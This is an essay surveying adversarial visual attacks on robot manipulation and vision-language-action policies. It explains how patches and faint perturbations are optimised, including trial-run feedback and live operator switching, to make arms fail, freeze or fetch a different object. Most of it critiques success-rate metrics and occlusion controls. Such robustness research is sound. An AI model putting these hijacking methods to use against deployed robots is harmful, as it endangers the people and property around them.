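# Adversarial visual attacks on robot manipulation policies and whether they need closed-loop adaptation

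## How a robot policy uses its camera and where an attacker could use feedback

A manipulation policy is a neural network that turns camera images into movements of a robot arm. Engineers usually train one on recordings of a person operating the robot, so that it learns tasks such as putting a carton in a basket or opening a drawer without anyone programming the individual motions. An adversarial visual attack changes the images that reach the policy so that the arm moves wrongly. The change can be faint noise over the whole image or a small square of brightly coloured pixels in one corner. The attacker normally finds it by numerical optimisation against all or part of the policy.

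Adversarial visual attacks come from image classification, where researchers showed more than ten years ago that tiny changes to a photograph can change the label a classifier assigns. Unlike a classifier, which handles one photograph at a time, a robot policy handles a stream of images, and each action it outputs changes the scene in the next image. An attacker who computes an image change in advance therefore cannot know exactly which images it will be applied to. Some researchers report that such a change still works without being adjusted to what the robot does, while others treat live adjustment as indispensable. They disagree partly because they use "closed loop" to mean different things.

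### From image to action and back

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, write the robot's control loop as two equations:

$$a_t = f(x_t, l), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t, a_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the camera image at step $t$, $l$ is the written instruction, $f$ is the policy and $a_t$ is the action. For a typical arm, the action is seven numbers, six for small changes in the hand's position and orientation and one for the gripper. The state $s_t$ covers the arm and the objects, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the physics that determines how the action changes that state. The camera image of the new state is $x_{t+1}$.

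When an attacker puts a patch on the image, the policy computes a different action and the arm moves to a slightly different place. From the next step on, the image differs both because the patch is on it and because the arm is in the wrong place. The arm may now be in a position that nobody demonstrated, where the policy's next action is even worse. But the policy may also correct the error. For example, if the new image shows the gripper to the left of the carton, the next action may move it right.

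Many policies predict a sequence of actions, called an action chunk, from one image, and the robot executes them before the next prediction. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the main policy predicts eight actions at a time and the robot executes 20 actions per second, so the policy uses a new image only every 0.4 seconds. Altering the images in between has no effect. *Crossway Diffusion* (2023) describes the same cycle for another type of policy, which finishes one action sequence, observes, and generates the next. Some set-ups execute only the first part of each chunk and then predict again, which engineers call receding-horizon control. An attacker who wants to react to the robot therefore gets one opportunity per prediction, regardless of how many video frames pass. Below, "at each step" means at each prediction.

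### The policies and the simulated tasks

Most of these systems learn by behaviour cloning. Someone operates the robot while a computer records pairs of observation and action, and the network learns to reproduce the action from the observation. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, trained policies this way from 80 demonstrations of removing a piece of foam from a flesh-like phantom and 100 of suturing. One of their policies, ACT (Action Chunking Transformer), outputs chunks of actions directly, while the others produce actions differently.

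A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them into an action sequence over several rounds. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reported an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods across 15 tasks. Features of the image guide every round, and the repeated refinement doesn't seem to remove the effect of a small visual disturbance. When Yin, Chai and colleagues raised the number of rounds from 3 to 20 in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026), the sideways push from their patches stayed about the same (140 pixels against 152).

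Vision-language-action models (VLAs) build on a network pretrained on images and text, and take a written instruction as well as an image. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open VLA with seven billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations. A visual encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projector maps these into the input space of a language model, and the language model outputs the action autoregressively, one token at a time. Each number in the action becomes one of 256 tokens, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) explains, and each prediction uses a single image, with no memory of earlier ones. OpenVLA-OFT, from *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), replaces the token output with a small network that produces continuous numbers. The model in *π0* (2024) uses flow matching, which learns a velocity field that moves random numbers towards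 a plausible action chunk.

Most of the VLA experiments run in a simulator called LIBERO. *LIBERO* (2023) presented it for research on lifelong learning, meaning how a robot carries knowledge from one task to the next, but attack researchers use it just for its automatically scored household tasks. They mostly work with four suites of ten tasks each. A run fails if the robot does not finish within a step limit, which Wang and colleagues set at 220 steps for the Spatial suite, 280 for Object, 300 for Goal and 520 for Long. At 20 steps per second, the longest limit is 26 seconds of robot time.

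### Two ways to alter the image

Let $x$ be the clean image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ the altered one. A perturbation bounded per pixel adds a little to every pixel:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(x + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The bound $\epsilon$ is the largest change that any pixel may undergo. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, use 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255, which is hard to notice. A patch confines the change to a small region and replaces whatever was there:

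$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot \delta.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Pixels inside the patch can take any colour. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) uses a common patch size of 50 by 50 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, about 5% of the area. A patch needs different control conditions from a faint perturbation of the whole image because the patch hides part of the view, while the perturbation hides almost nothing. Some attacks combine the two approaches, such as that of Yin and colleagues, which covers a quarter of the image but also caps the change at 64/255.

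To find $\delta$, an attacker first defines a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from its goal. For disruption, the loss can reward any large difference between the attacked action and the clean one. For steering, it can measure the distance to a chosen action, such as the clean action plus an extra tilt of the wrist. Because the policy is a chain of differentiable operations, a computer can work backwards from the loss to compute the gradient, which gives the direction of change that would help most for every pixel. The attack moves all the pixels a small step in that direction, brings any excessive change back inside the bound, and repeats. Averaging the loss over many images produces one perturbation that works tolerably on all of them. Xu and colleagues allow up to 50,000 such updates, with 16 images in each.

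The loss here measures predictions on a set of images, but not whether the carton ends up in the basket, because that depends on physics and several hundred later predictions.

### Three loops, one name

The robot's own feedback is the cycle of looking, acting and looking again. It runs in every experiment that lets the robot act, even if the attacker does nothing after the start. Wu and colleagues use "closed-loop setting" in this sense. The patch in their experiments never changes and stays at the same place in the image throughout the attack, but its effect on the robot still varies from moment to moment because the policy combines it with a new scene each time.

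Ye and colleagues use feedback from trial runs while constructing the attack. They let the robot act under the current perturbation, record the states it reaches, and query the same policy about those states with the attacker's instruction in place of the user's. The policy's answers become the targets for the next updates, and the process repeats for up to 15 rounds with the faint perturbations and 10 with the patches. They call this closed-loop optimisation, and the feedback mattered in one scene, where the perturbation from trial runs succeeded while three fitted to recorded images failed when the robot moved, even though those three matched the desired actions better on the recorded images. The perturbation stays fixed once construction is over, so "Closed-Loop" in the paper's title refers to how the attack is built, not to live adaptation.

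Attacker feedback during deployment means that the attacker uses information from the current run to change the perturbation while the robot is working. Yin and colleagues do this with a person at a keyboard, and Jin and colleagues with a computer that processes each camera frame. Only this loop counts as closed-loop adaptation for the question above, and a study can include one or both of the other loops without testing it.

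### A ladder of attacker feedback

The arrangements form a rough ladder, from an attacker who does everything beforehand to one who computes a new perturbation for every prediction.

| Rung | What changes during the run | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed perturbation, optimised on recorded images | Nothing | Weights of the policy or its encoder; recorded images; one chance to put the perturbation in view | Xu and colleagues; Jin and colleagues |
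| Fixed perturbation, optimised with trial runs | Nothing | The same, plus a simulator or robot on which to run the policy repeatedly | Ye and colleagues |
| Replayed sequence | The perturbation, on a schedule set in advance | Weights beforehand; control of the image stream; a way to start the schedule on time | |
| Precomputed set with an operator | The operator's choice from the set | Weights beforehand; a live view of the robot; control of the image stream | Yin and colleagues |
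| New perturbation at each step | The perturbation itself | Weights or a trained generator; the current image; control of the stream; enough computing speed | Jin and colleagues |

The attack by Wang and colleagues falls between a patch fixed before the run and one that keeps adapting during it. Their attacker watches the first 40 frames of a run, computes one patch from them, and leaves it in place, unchanged, for the rest of the run. Their formulation applies the patch from the next frame, without allowing for the time needed to compute or place it.

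The table has no example of a replayed sequence. Yin and colleagues contrast choosing commands live with using a list fixed in advance, but the open-loop condition in their experiment keeps the same patch throughout, so it belongs on the lowest rung.

Attacks that use camera feedback differ widely in speed. In the foam-removal task of Jin and colleagues, loading a fixed perturbation took 0.1 milliseconds per image. A small generator network, trained beforehand to turn each frame into a perturbation, took between 4 and 14 milliseconds. Running the gradient procedure afresh on every image took about 85 milliseconds against ACT, but over 3 seconds against π0 and over 4.6 seconds against the diffusion policy. The last two times are too long for a robot that needs an image every 0.4 seconds, unless the attacker also delays the video. Nine students who watched recordings of the attacked robot spotted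 the gradient attack soonest, after 1.8 seconds on average, because the computation visibly slowed the stream. The test was informal, but it suggests that some results for recomputed perturbations describe a robot that waits while the attacker computes each one.

How much an attacker must know about the policy is separate from how much feedback he uses. A white-box attacker has the policy's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker has no access to weights or gradients, and can at most query the policy and observe its outputs, or build a perturbation against another model and hope it transfers. The attack by Xu and colleagues needs access only to the encoder, while the earlier VLA attacks they compare against also need the language model's weights. Wang and colleagues call their attacker grey-box, but he may use any model-side information the optimisation requires,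 including internal attention maps, so he is close to white-box in practice.

Nearly all the evidence on every rung comes from attacks built with white-box access to a policy. Jin and colleagues say this of their own work, in which only the transfer tests approach black-box conditions. In those tests, a fixed perturbation built against ACT did poorly against π0.

Using more feedback doesn't make every requirement of an attack harder to meet. In Yin and colleagues' study, the operator needs no gradients once the patches exist and only has to watch and use a keyboard. But the operator does need write access to the camera stream throughout the attack, whereas an attacker with a fixed patch might need only a printed copy.

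### One carton of milk

In one LIBERO task that Ye and colleagues use, the instruction is to place the milk in the basket, and a container of tomato sauce stands nearby.

If the attacker only wants to stop the milk from arriving, a fixed perturbation has a good chance of working. A grasp must be accurate to within a centimetre or so, so an error in any direction will do, as long as the robot keeps failing until the steps run out. But the effect depends on the policy. Jin and colleagues tested a similar physical pick-and-place task, in which the robot grasps a foam fragment and carries it to a container. A fixed perturbation reduced π0 from 7 successes in 10 trials to none, but ACT only from 9 to 6. A fresh perturbation for every image reduced both to zero. With ten trials per condition these figures are coarse, but they suggest that an attacker can disrupt π0 without feedback, and ACT only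 partly.

Suppose instead that the attacker wants the robot to put the tomato sauce in the basket. The attacker need not adjust the perturbation during the run, because the policy already has the skill of fetching tomato sauce. If the perturbation makes the policy act as though the instruction had named the sauce, the policy will use camera feedback to correct its own movements. When the gripper comes down slightly to one side, the next image shows the error and the policy moves the gripper over. Fixed patches achieved this kind of redirection in about half of Ye and colleagues' LIBERO runs. Trial runs can help the attacker find and fix near misses while constructing the perturbation.

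The policy's own corrections stop helping the attacker when the goal is somewhere no demonstration put the milk, such as an arbitrary spot at the edge of the table. The policy hasn't learned to home in on that spot, so it won't bring a stray arm back towards it. A patch meant to move the arm left will also move it a little up or down, and these small errors add up. Yin and colleagues measured this drift in PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block around a plane. The robot drifted steadily off its line when they held one directional patch for 150 steps, but the drift stayed low when a person switched between the same patches in response to what the robot was doing. Because the patches were identical in both conditions, the difference comes from choosing them live, though the experiment measured drift rather than task completion.

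Replaying the operator's key presses would work on the milk carton only as long as the run matched the rehearsal. If the carton slipped, the replay would continue and the gripper would move to the edge of the table empty. In a deterministic simulator with an identical starting position, a replay reproduces the original run, including any slip, so its success is no evidence that the same key presses would work in a changed layout.

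Recomputing the perturbation at each step was not the most effective method in Jin and colleagues' steering tests, which tried to tilt one wrist joint during foam removal. The recomputed perturbation shifted that joint by 0.8% in the requested direction with ACT, and by 1.1% and 0.6% in the wrong direction with the diffusion policy and π0. The trained generator did better, at 1.9% to 4.6%, but it was also allowed to change the image more visibly, so live access to the frames cannot explain all of the improvement. Neither method had any information about where the foam should go. Both used the current frame at every step to alter the next action, but neither checked whether the robot was getting closer to a destination.

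## Deciding what counts as a successful attack

Whether an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker wanted. The best result in Jin and colleagues' steering tests was a 4.6% shift in one wrist joint. That is a success if the goal was only to influence the wrist, but close to nothing if the goal was to make the foam land outside its container. Researchers use "attack success" for both kinds of outcome and for others, including a task that runs out of time, an arm that freezes on command and a robot that fetches the wrong object. They usually report a single attack success rate (ASR), so two papers can give the same figure for quite different events.

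### Changed predictions on recorded images

The cheapest measurement needs no robot at all. A researcher takes recorded images, adds the perturbation, and compares what the policy predicts with and without it:

$$D_t = \|f(x'_t, l) - f(x_t, l)\|.$$

Action deviation measures how much a perturbation changes the policy's output. It is closely related to the loss that many attacks optimise, so a well-optimised perturbation tends to score high on it. A high score shows that the perturbation affects the policy's actions, but it is weak evidence that the robot will fail its task.

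Simply counting changed predictions would be worse. Neighbouring action tokens (or bins) in OpenVLA differ by only about 0.007, according to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024). An attack could change the predicted bin on every image and barely move the arm. The paper therefore introduces a measure based on distance, the normalised action discrepancy (NAD):

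$$\mathrm{NAD} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} \frac{|\hat{a}^i - a^i_{\mathrm{gt}}|}{\max\left(|a^i_{\mathrm{gt}} - a^i_{\min}|,\ |a^i_{\mathrm{gt}} - a^i_{\max}|\right)}.$$

Here $I$ is the set of action components under attack, $\hat{a}^i$ is the predicted value under the patch, $a^i_{\mathrm{gt}}$ is the demonstrator's value, and the denominator is the largest error possible within that component's range. A NAD of 0 means the policy matches the demonstration exactly. Because NAD measures error against the demonstration rather than the policy's own clean prediction, an unattacked policy would also score above zero, but the results table leaves that baseline blank.

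The same experiments show that NAD tracks failure only loosely. The UPA attack is designed to push the robot's hand away from its intended direction, while UMA, which comes from image classification, makes the correct bins unlikely. When both targeted the three position components, UPA had the higher NAD (14.5% against 11.4%) but caused fewer failures on LIBERO (89.7% against 99.5%). UPA patches optimised on real-robot recordings had a much higher NAD still, 26.9%, but caused failures in only 70.7% of LIBERO runs. That last comparison is a bit unfair because the NAD figures come from different datasets and the real recordings are more varied, but ranking these patches by NAD would still not have ranked them by the failures they caused.

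One reason is that NAD averages the size of errors and ignores whether they add up. Suppose a patch adds 1 mm of leftward motion at each of 50 steps. If the policy doesn't correct for it, the gripper ends up 5 cm off and misses the carton. A patch that adds 5 mm per step, alternating left and right, has five times the average deviation but leaves the gripper within 5 mm of its path. The effect of an error also depends on when it occurs. A large error that would ruin a grasp can be harmless while the arm is crossing empty space, and the policy may use the next few images to steer back.

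Some components of the action also matter less than others. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities* includes a targeted attack that drives one chosen component to zero. For six of the seven components, the attack caused failures in 87% to nearly 100% of runs. For rotation about the x-axis, the failure rate was only 67.6%, and it fell to 37.4% on the Object suite. The robot still deviated strongly in those runs. The paper attributes the lower rate to many tasks not depending on that rotation, which seems plausible because a robot hand can pick up a can at almost any roll angle.

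### Failures that would have happened anyway

To learn whether the carton arrives, a researcher has to let the robot act. The simplest score is the raw ASR, the share of attacked runs that fail:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{raw}} = \frac{N_{\mathrm{fail}}}{N} = 1 - \mathrm{SR}_{\mathrm{attack}},$$

where $\mathrm{SR}_{\mathrm{attack}}$ is the success rate under attack. Wang and colleagues use this definition. So do Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which presents DURA, an attack that uses an image generator to make its patches look like ordinary pictures.

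Attack success is hard to judge because robots also fail without being attacked. In the DURA results for OpenVLA, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the "attack success rate" is 23.5% with no patch. It is 39.5% with a harmless patch, which has ordinary picture content and is not optimised against the policy, and 100% with the patch that DURA optimises using white-box access.

One way to remove the baseline failures is to ask what share of the available successes the patch destroyed. With $b$ for the failure rate without a patch and $a$ for the failure rate with one:

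$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{corrected}} = \frac{a - b}{1 - b}.$$

For the harmless patch this gives (39.5 − 23.5) / (100 − 23.5), or about 21%, while the white-box patch stays at 100%. The correction doesn't change the conclusion about the main attack, but it reduces the harmless patch's apparent effect from two failures in every five runs to one in every five that the policy could otherwise have completed. That is still a high rate for an image that wasn't designed to cause failures.

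The correction matters more for middling results and for comparisons between suites. The table below applies it to the harmless patch and to DURA's black-box patch, built using only the policy's predicted actions. All values are percentages.

| LIBERO suite | No patch, raw | Harmless patch, raw | Harmless patch, corrected | Black-box patch, raw | Black-box patch, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
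| Spatial | 15.3 | 27.0 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Object | 11.6 | 38.0 | 29.9 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Goal | 20.8 | 26.0 | 6.6 | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| Long | 46.3 | 67.0 | 38.5 | 80.0 | 62.8 |
| Average of raw rates, then corrected | 23.5 | 39.5 | 20.9 | 86.0 | 81.7 |

The black-box patch's raw ASR is 12 points higher on Long than on Goal. Most of that gap disappears after correction, because the unattacked policy already fails nearly half of the Long tasks. Correcting the four values for the harmless patch before averaging them, rather than after, also changes the result slightly, from 20.9% to 22.2%.

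TMA-NES, a competing black-box attack in the same study, reaches a raw ASR of 42.3%, less than three percentage points above the harmless patch. That gap could well be chance, and on the Object suite TMA-NES caused slightly fewer failures than the harmless patch (36% against 38%).

These figures are for π0 only. On π0-FAST, a related policy that outputs its action chunks as tokens, Han and colleagues report failure rates of 14.5% with no patch, 20.8% with the harmless patch and again 100% with the optimised one. The harmless patch reduces this policy's successes by only about 7%, so it would be a mistake to apply the 21% reduction for π0 to other policies.

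OpenVLA's four no-patch failure rates match those in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* to the decimal, so Han and colleagues may have taken them from earlier work instead of measuring them. One of the rates is 15.3%, which no whole number of failures out of 100 or 500 runs would give. The harmless-patch rates are all whole percentages, as 100 runs per suite would produce. If the two rows come from different runs, the subtraction compares two averages, and nobody can check what the patch did in any particular episode.

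### Which runs failed, and not just how many

The alternative is to run each episode twice from the same starting position, with and without the perturbation. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, do this for textures on objects such as tablecloths. They report a clean-conditioned attack success rate (cASR), the share of episodes solved by the unattacked policy that fail under attack:

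$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{\sum_i C_i (1 - A_i)}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

$C_i$ is 1 if the policy completes episode $i$ in the reference condition and 0 if not, and $A_i$ is defined the same way for the attacked run. Episodes that fail in the reference condition are excluded.

It would be natural to expect cASR and the corrected rate from the previous section to agree. They agree only under a particular assumption. Let $q$ be the share of baseline failures that fail again under the patch. The attacked failure rate is then made up of old failures that persist and new failures:

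$$a = bq + (1-b)\,\mathrm{cASR}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{cASR} = \frac{a - bq}{1-b}.$$

The corrected rate is the special case $q = 1$, which assumes that every episode that fails without the patch also fails with it. If the patch makes some of those episodes succeed, the corrected rate misses an equal number of new failures. The cASR of DURA's harmless patch could therefore be anywhere from 21%, if none of those episodes succeeded with the patch, to 52%, if all of them did. The white-box patch's cASR must be 100%, because every run with that patch fails and $q$ is therefore 1.

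A visual change can rescue episodes that the policy would otherwise fail. In one of Xia and colleagues' tests, OpenVLA-OFT attempted 30 episodes on the Object suite. It succeeded in 60.0% of them in the reference condition and in 66.7% with a random natural texture that was not optimised for the task. The texture was slightly helpful by the corrected rate, which was −11%, but its cASR was 33.3%. These percentages imply that the policy failed 6 of the 18 episodes it had solved in the reference condition and solved 8 of the 12 it had failed.

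The same gap appears across all eight combinations of policy and suite. Random textures have an average cASR of 19.7%, while the corrected rate computed from the average success rates (84.2% and 79.2%) is about 6%.

Because cASR compares paired runs of the same episode, it can count random failures as successful attacks. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of succeeding on every run, and a patch has no effect. Running each episode once without the patch and once with it would give a cASR of about 20%, since a fifth of the episodes that succeeded the first time would fail the second time. The corrected rate, which uses averages, would correctly be about zero. To detect this problem, a researcher can run the unattacked policy a second time and compute its cASR as if the rerun were an attack.

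Chance probably doesn't explain most of the random-texture result. The average cASR was 31.8% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7.5% for π0.5, the other policy in the study. Only π0.5 generates its actions from random numbers, so if chance were the cause, we would expect π0.5 to have the higher rate. More likely, many of OpenVLA-OFT's runs are close to the border between success and failure, so almost any change in the image turns some successes into failures and some failures into successes.

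Studies also differ in what they count as "clean". Xia and colleagues' reference runs have a solid black, white or red block where the texture would go, so their cASR measures the effect of replacing plain colour with a texture and excludes any damage caused by the block itself. DURA's 23.5% comes from scenes with nothing added.

### Runs that finish late

A robot that delivers the milk after a long detour counts as a plain success under raw ASR. Wang and colleagues wanted to give their short-prefix attack credit for such delays, so they also report a normalised attack success rate (nASR). For each run $r$:

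$$\mathrm{nASR}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the task fails,} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\max\left(0,\ T_{\mathrm{attack}}(r) - T_{\mathrm{benign}}(r)\right)}{T_{\max}(r) + 1 - T_{\mathrm{benign}}(r)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$T_{\mathrm{benign}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{attack}}$ are the numbers of steps the robot needs without and with the patch, and $T_{\max}$ is the step limit. If the robot normally delivers the milk in 120 steps, takes 200 under attack, and has a limit of 280, the run scores 80/161, or about 50%. With a limit of 520, the same 80-step (four-second) delay would score 20%. nASR measures the share of spare steps the attack used up, so it depends on the limit.

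The two scores can differ widely. On the Long suite, when the attacker had seen only ten frames of the run, Wang and colleagues' version of an earlier attack called UADA had a raw ASR of 12.0% and an nASR of 73.3%. If both averages cover the same runs, those in which the robot succeeded used up about 70% of their spare time on average. A reader who saw only the 73.3% might think the robot usually failed, although it finished the job 88% of the time. Papers should therefore report the failure rate alongside every nASR.

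That 12.0% is also strange because OpenVLA fails 46.3% of Long runs without any attack in the DURA table, so the attack would seem to have greatly raised the robot's success rate. Wang and colleagues report no unattacked success rate for their simulations, which makes the discrepancy hard to resolve. They may have kept only the episodes that the policy solves without a patch. The formula suggests this, because $T_{\mathrm{benign}}$ has no obvious value for a run that never finishes. In that case, the ASR column would contain clean-conditioned rates, which would not be comparable with DURA's raw rates.

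Like cASR, nASR is above zero even for a patch that does nothing, because completion times vary slightly from run to run and the formula counts slower runs as damage but does not offset them with faster ones. An unattacked rerun again provides the baseline.

### Leaving the path

Some researchers measure the robot's path as well as whether it finished the task. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested a 3 cm textured ball against two VLAs on 13 manipulation tasks. The ball lowered average success rates by 31.2% to 39.9%, and the robot's path deviated by 19% to 27%, even in attempts that partly succeeded. Path deviation can reveal an effect that a pass-or-fail score misses. But the path also varies between unattacked runs of the same task, so some of the measured deviation is normal variation.

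A study of self-driving models offers a way to deal with this. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonBreak*, garbled the text input of the models and never touched the images, so their results have no bearing on visual attacks, but their measure carries over. At every step they calculate how far the attacked car is from a reference path and subtract how far the unattacked car was from it at the same step:

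$$\Delta_t = D(o'_t, o^{\mathrm{ref}}_t) - D(o^0_t, o^{\mathrm{ref}}_t).$$

$o'_t$ and $o^0_t$ are the positions with and without the attack, and $o^{\mathrm{ref}}_t$ is the reference position. $\Delta_t$ is the excess deviation. The attack succeeds if there is an unbroken window $W$ of at least $w$ steps in which the average excess is above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\exists\, W,\ |W| \ge w: \quad \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} \Delta_t > \delta.$$

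The window is a compromise between averaging over the whole run, which would dilute a serious swerve near the end, and counting any single step over the threshold, which might be noise.

For a robot arm, the reference could be a recorded demonstration. A fixed reference is less natural for an arm than for a car in its lane, because there are many good ways to reach a carton, and approaching from the other side isn't an error. The subtraction also relies on one unattacked run, which may have been unusually good or bad. And since any qualifying window satisfies the rule, a long run is more likely to satisfy it by chance. Applying the rule to a second unattacked run would show how often that happens.

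Researchers choose both the threshold for success and the number of tries, and both affect the attack success rate (ASR). In the part of their study where the models only predict a path and the car doesn't drive, Teymoorianfard and colleagues count an attack as successful if any one of up to 100 garbled inputs works. They report that the ASR rises with more tries and falls with stricter thresholds. Some of that rise is simple probability. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 tries would give an ASR of 63%. The same inflation would affect a manipulation study that tried many patches on the test episodes and reported the best. Xia and colleagues avoid it by choosing among four candidate textures on one set of starting positions and testing the winner on others.

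### Getting the action or the task that the attacker wanted

All the scores so far measure disruption, regardless of how the robot goes wrong. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that an attack made the arm freeze, since an arm that waves about and drops the carton also fails. The attack in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities* that drives one component to zero has a specific target, but its main results are failure rates. Those rates support a claim that the attack disrupts the robot, but not yet that it controls the robot.

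Han and colleagues add a measure that speaks to control, which they call attack precision. For each run they take the share of steps whose action matches the target, and then average over the $N$ runs:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{T^{(i)}_{\mathrm{target}}}{T^{(i)}}.$$

When the target was freezing, the white-box patch reached an attack precision of 82.0% on OpenVLA, ranging from 61% to 99% across suites. The robot failed its task in every run, so the ASR was 100% even in the suite where about two steps in five were not the targeted action. The black-box patch had a precision of 67.3%.

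Attack precision needs a baseline as much as ASR does. Even with no patch, the policy "froze" in 25.0% of its steps. Comparing the optimised patch with this figure can't separate the effect of optimising the patch from the effect of inserting one, so it isn't enough to support Han and colleagues' conclusion that the optimisation caused the freezing. That would require the precision of the harmless patch, which they don't report, although they ran that patch for the ASR comparison.

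A subtler problem with freezing as a target is that part of the rise in precision could be a by-product of failure. A run ends when the robot completes the task or reaches the step limit, so a robot that fumbles a grasp and then stalls will spend hundreds of steps motionless, whatever caused the fumble. "Move forward", another target that Han and colleagues use on the real robot, would be less exposed to this problem, because a robot that has failed is less likely to keep moving in one particular direction than to stay still.

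An attacker who wants the tomato sauce in the basket needs a still stronger result, because matching a target action at most steps doesn't guarantee that the sauce ends up there. Success here means the robot completes the target task, as scored by the same kind of automatic check used for the user's own task. The choice of which episodes to count also matters. If the policy can't fetch the sauce even when asked directly, a failed redirection is better evidence of the policy's limited skills than of a weak attack.

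*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which attacks through the written instruction, handles this with an "attackable subset". A pair of episode and target belongs to it only if the policy completes the user's task when asked normally and completes the attacker's task when asked for that directly, both in the same scene. With $B_i$ and $G_i$ for these two successes and $H_i$ for completion of the target under attack, a target-task rate on such a subset is

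$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\mathrm{target}} = \frac{\sum_i B_i G_i H_i}{\sum_i B_i G_i}.$$

If the search for an attack finds nothing, the pair stays in the denominator and counts as zero, so difficult cases can't quietly disappear.

The restriction makes the rate easier to interpret, but also higher than a casual reader might assume. If 70 of 100 pairs are attackable and an attack reaches the target in 35 of those, the target-task ASR is 50%, even though the attack succeeded in only 35 of the original 100. Both numbers are legitimate as long as the paper gives the size of the subset. A harmless patch is a useful control here too, because a robot with a partly blocked view may pick up the wrong container by mistake.

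### Matching claims to outcomes

| Claim about the perturbation | Outcome that can support it | Figure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| It changes what the policy predicts | Action deviation on the same images | Deviation under a harmless perturbation |
| It makes the robot fail | Raw ASR, or cASR on paired episodes | Failure rate without a patch and with a harmless one; for cASR, an unattacked rerun |
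| It slows the robot down | Extra steps in completed runs, or nASR | Failure rate; nASR of an unattacked rerun |
| It pushes the robot off its path | Excess deviation over a sustained window | Threshold, window length and result for an unattacked rerun |
| It produces a chosen action | Attack precision | Precision without a patch and with a harmless one |
| It produces a chosen task | Target-task completion on the attackable subset | Size of the subset; target completion with a harmless patch |

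## Separating the effect of the patch's content from occlusion

If a robot drops a milk carton while a patch is in view, it may have reacted to the patch's pattern, or the patch may simply have hidden the carton. Anyone judging a claim about adversarial optimisation needs to know which happened, even if an attacker who only wants failures does not. If a square of random noise causes as many failures, the optimisation added nothing.

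### Why any patch can do harm

The usual square patch is large enough to hide a small object, the gripper or part of the basket. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may occasionally cover important objects, because recorded images don't include object positions. A patch that stays at one place in a fixed camera's view hides the gripper only while the gripper passes behind it, which matters mostly during a grasp. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so a patch fixed in its image blocks the same part of the view near the fingers for the whole run. Wu and colleagues put the patch in both views when they attacked OpenVLA-OFT.

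A patch can also disrupt the policy without hiding anything useful. The demonstrations contain no squares of coloured noise, so the policy was never trained to act with one in view. The visual encoder also mixes information from different parts of the image, so a patch in an empty corner can change the features of a fully visible carton.

Besides any effect of its optimised content, a patch can affect the policy by covering part of the scene and by looking unusual. Comparing runs with the patch to runs without one can't separate these effects.

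### Controls and the explanations they test

To separate the effect of a patch's content from that of occlusion, researchers replace the optimised patch with one that shares only some of its properties, most commonly a random patch. Wu and colleagues keep the size and position the same and change only the pixel content. Xu and colleagues draw the pixel values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Valid pixel values run from 0 to 1, so about half of the draws are too low and about a sixth are too high. If the software clips them, the result is harsh speckle, mostly in saturated colours. A patch like that measures the combined effect of occlusion and speckle.

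A single-colour patch of the same size hides just as much of the scene but has almost no texture. If a grey square causes as many failures as the speckled patch, occlusion is the more likely cause. Xia and colleagues used a version of this control in their reference runs, with plain-coloured blocks. It is safer to try several colours, because the policy might respond to a white square as if it were a plate.

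Natural-looking patches test whether any structured picture would have the same effect as an adversarial patch. Han and colleagues use a harmless patch of this type. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a picture of a robot arm, which is an unusual control.

Shuffling the pixels of the optimised patch would keep its exact colours but destroy their arrangement. This would test whether the attack works merely because of the patch's colours, such as bright red and black. Shuffling small blocks instead of single pixels would also keep some local texture. This control is a suggestion, not established practice, and none of the patch studies compared in this section reports it.

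The last option is to move the patch without changing it. If it still causes failures where it covers only bare table, hiding the carton can't be the reason. If the failures stop, the patch may have worked by hiding the carton, or its pattern may only work in certain places. Testing a random patch at each new position would help to tell these explanations apart. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) moved each of its patches to 50 positions, but it measured whether a detector still flagged the patch, not whether the robot failed.

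| Control | What it shares with the optimised patch | Explanation it tests | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | Nothing | The robot would have failed anyway | Standard |
| Single-colour patch | Size and position | Hiding part of the view is enough | Xia and colleagues, on object surfaces |
| Random patch | Size, position, strong contrast | Hiding plus an unfamiliar texture is enough | Wu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues; Fu and colleagues |
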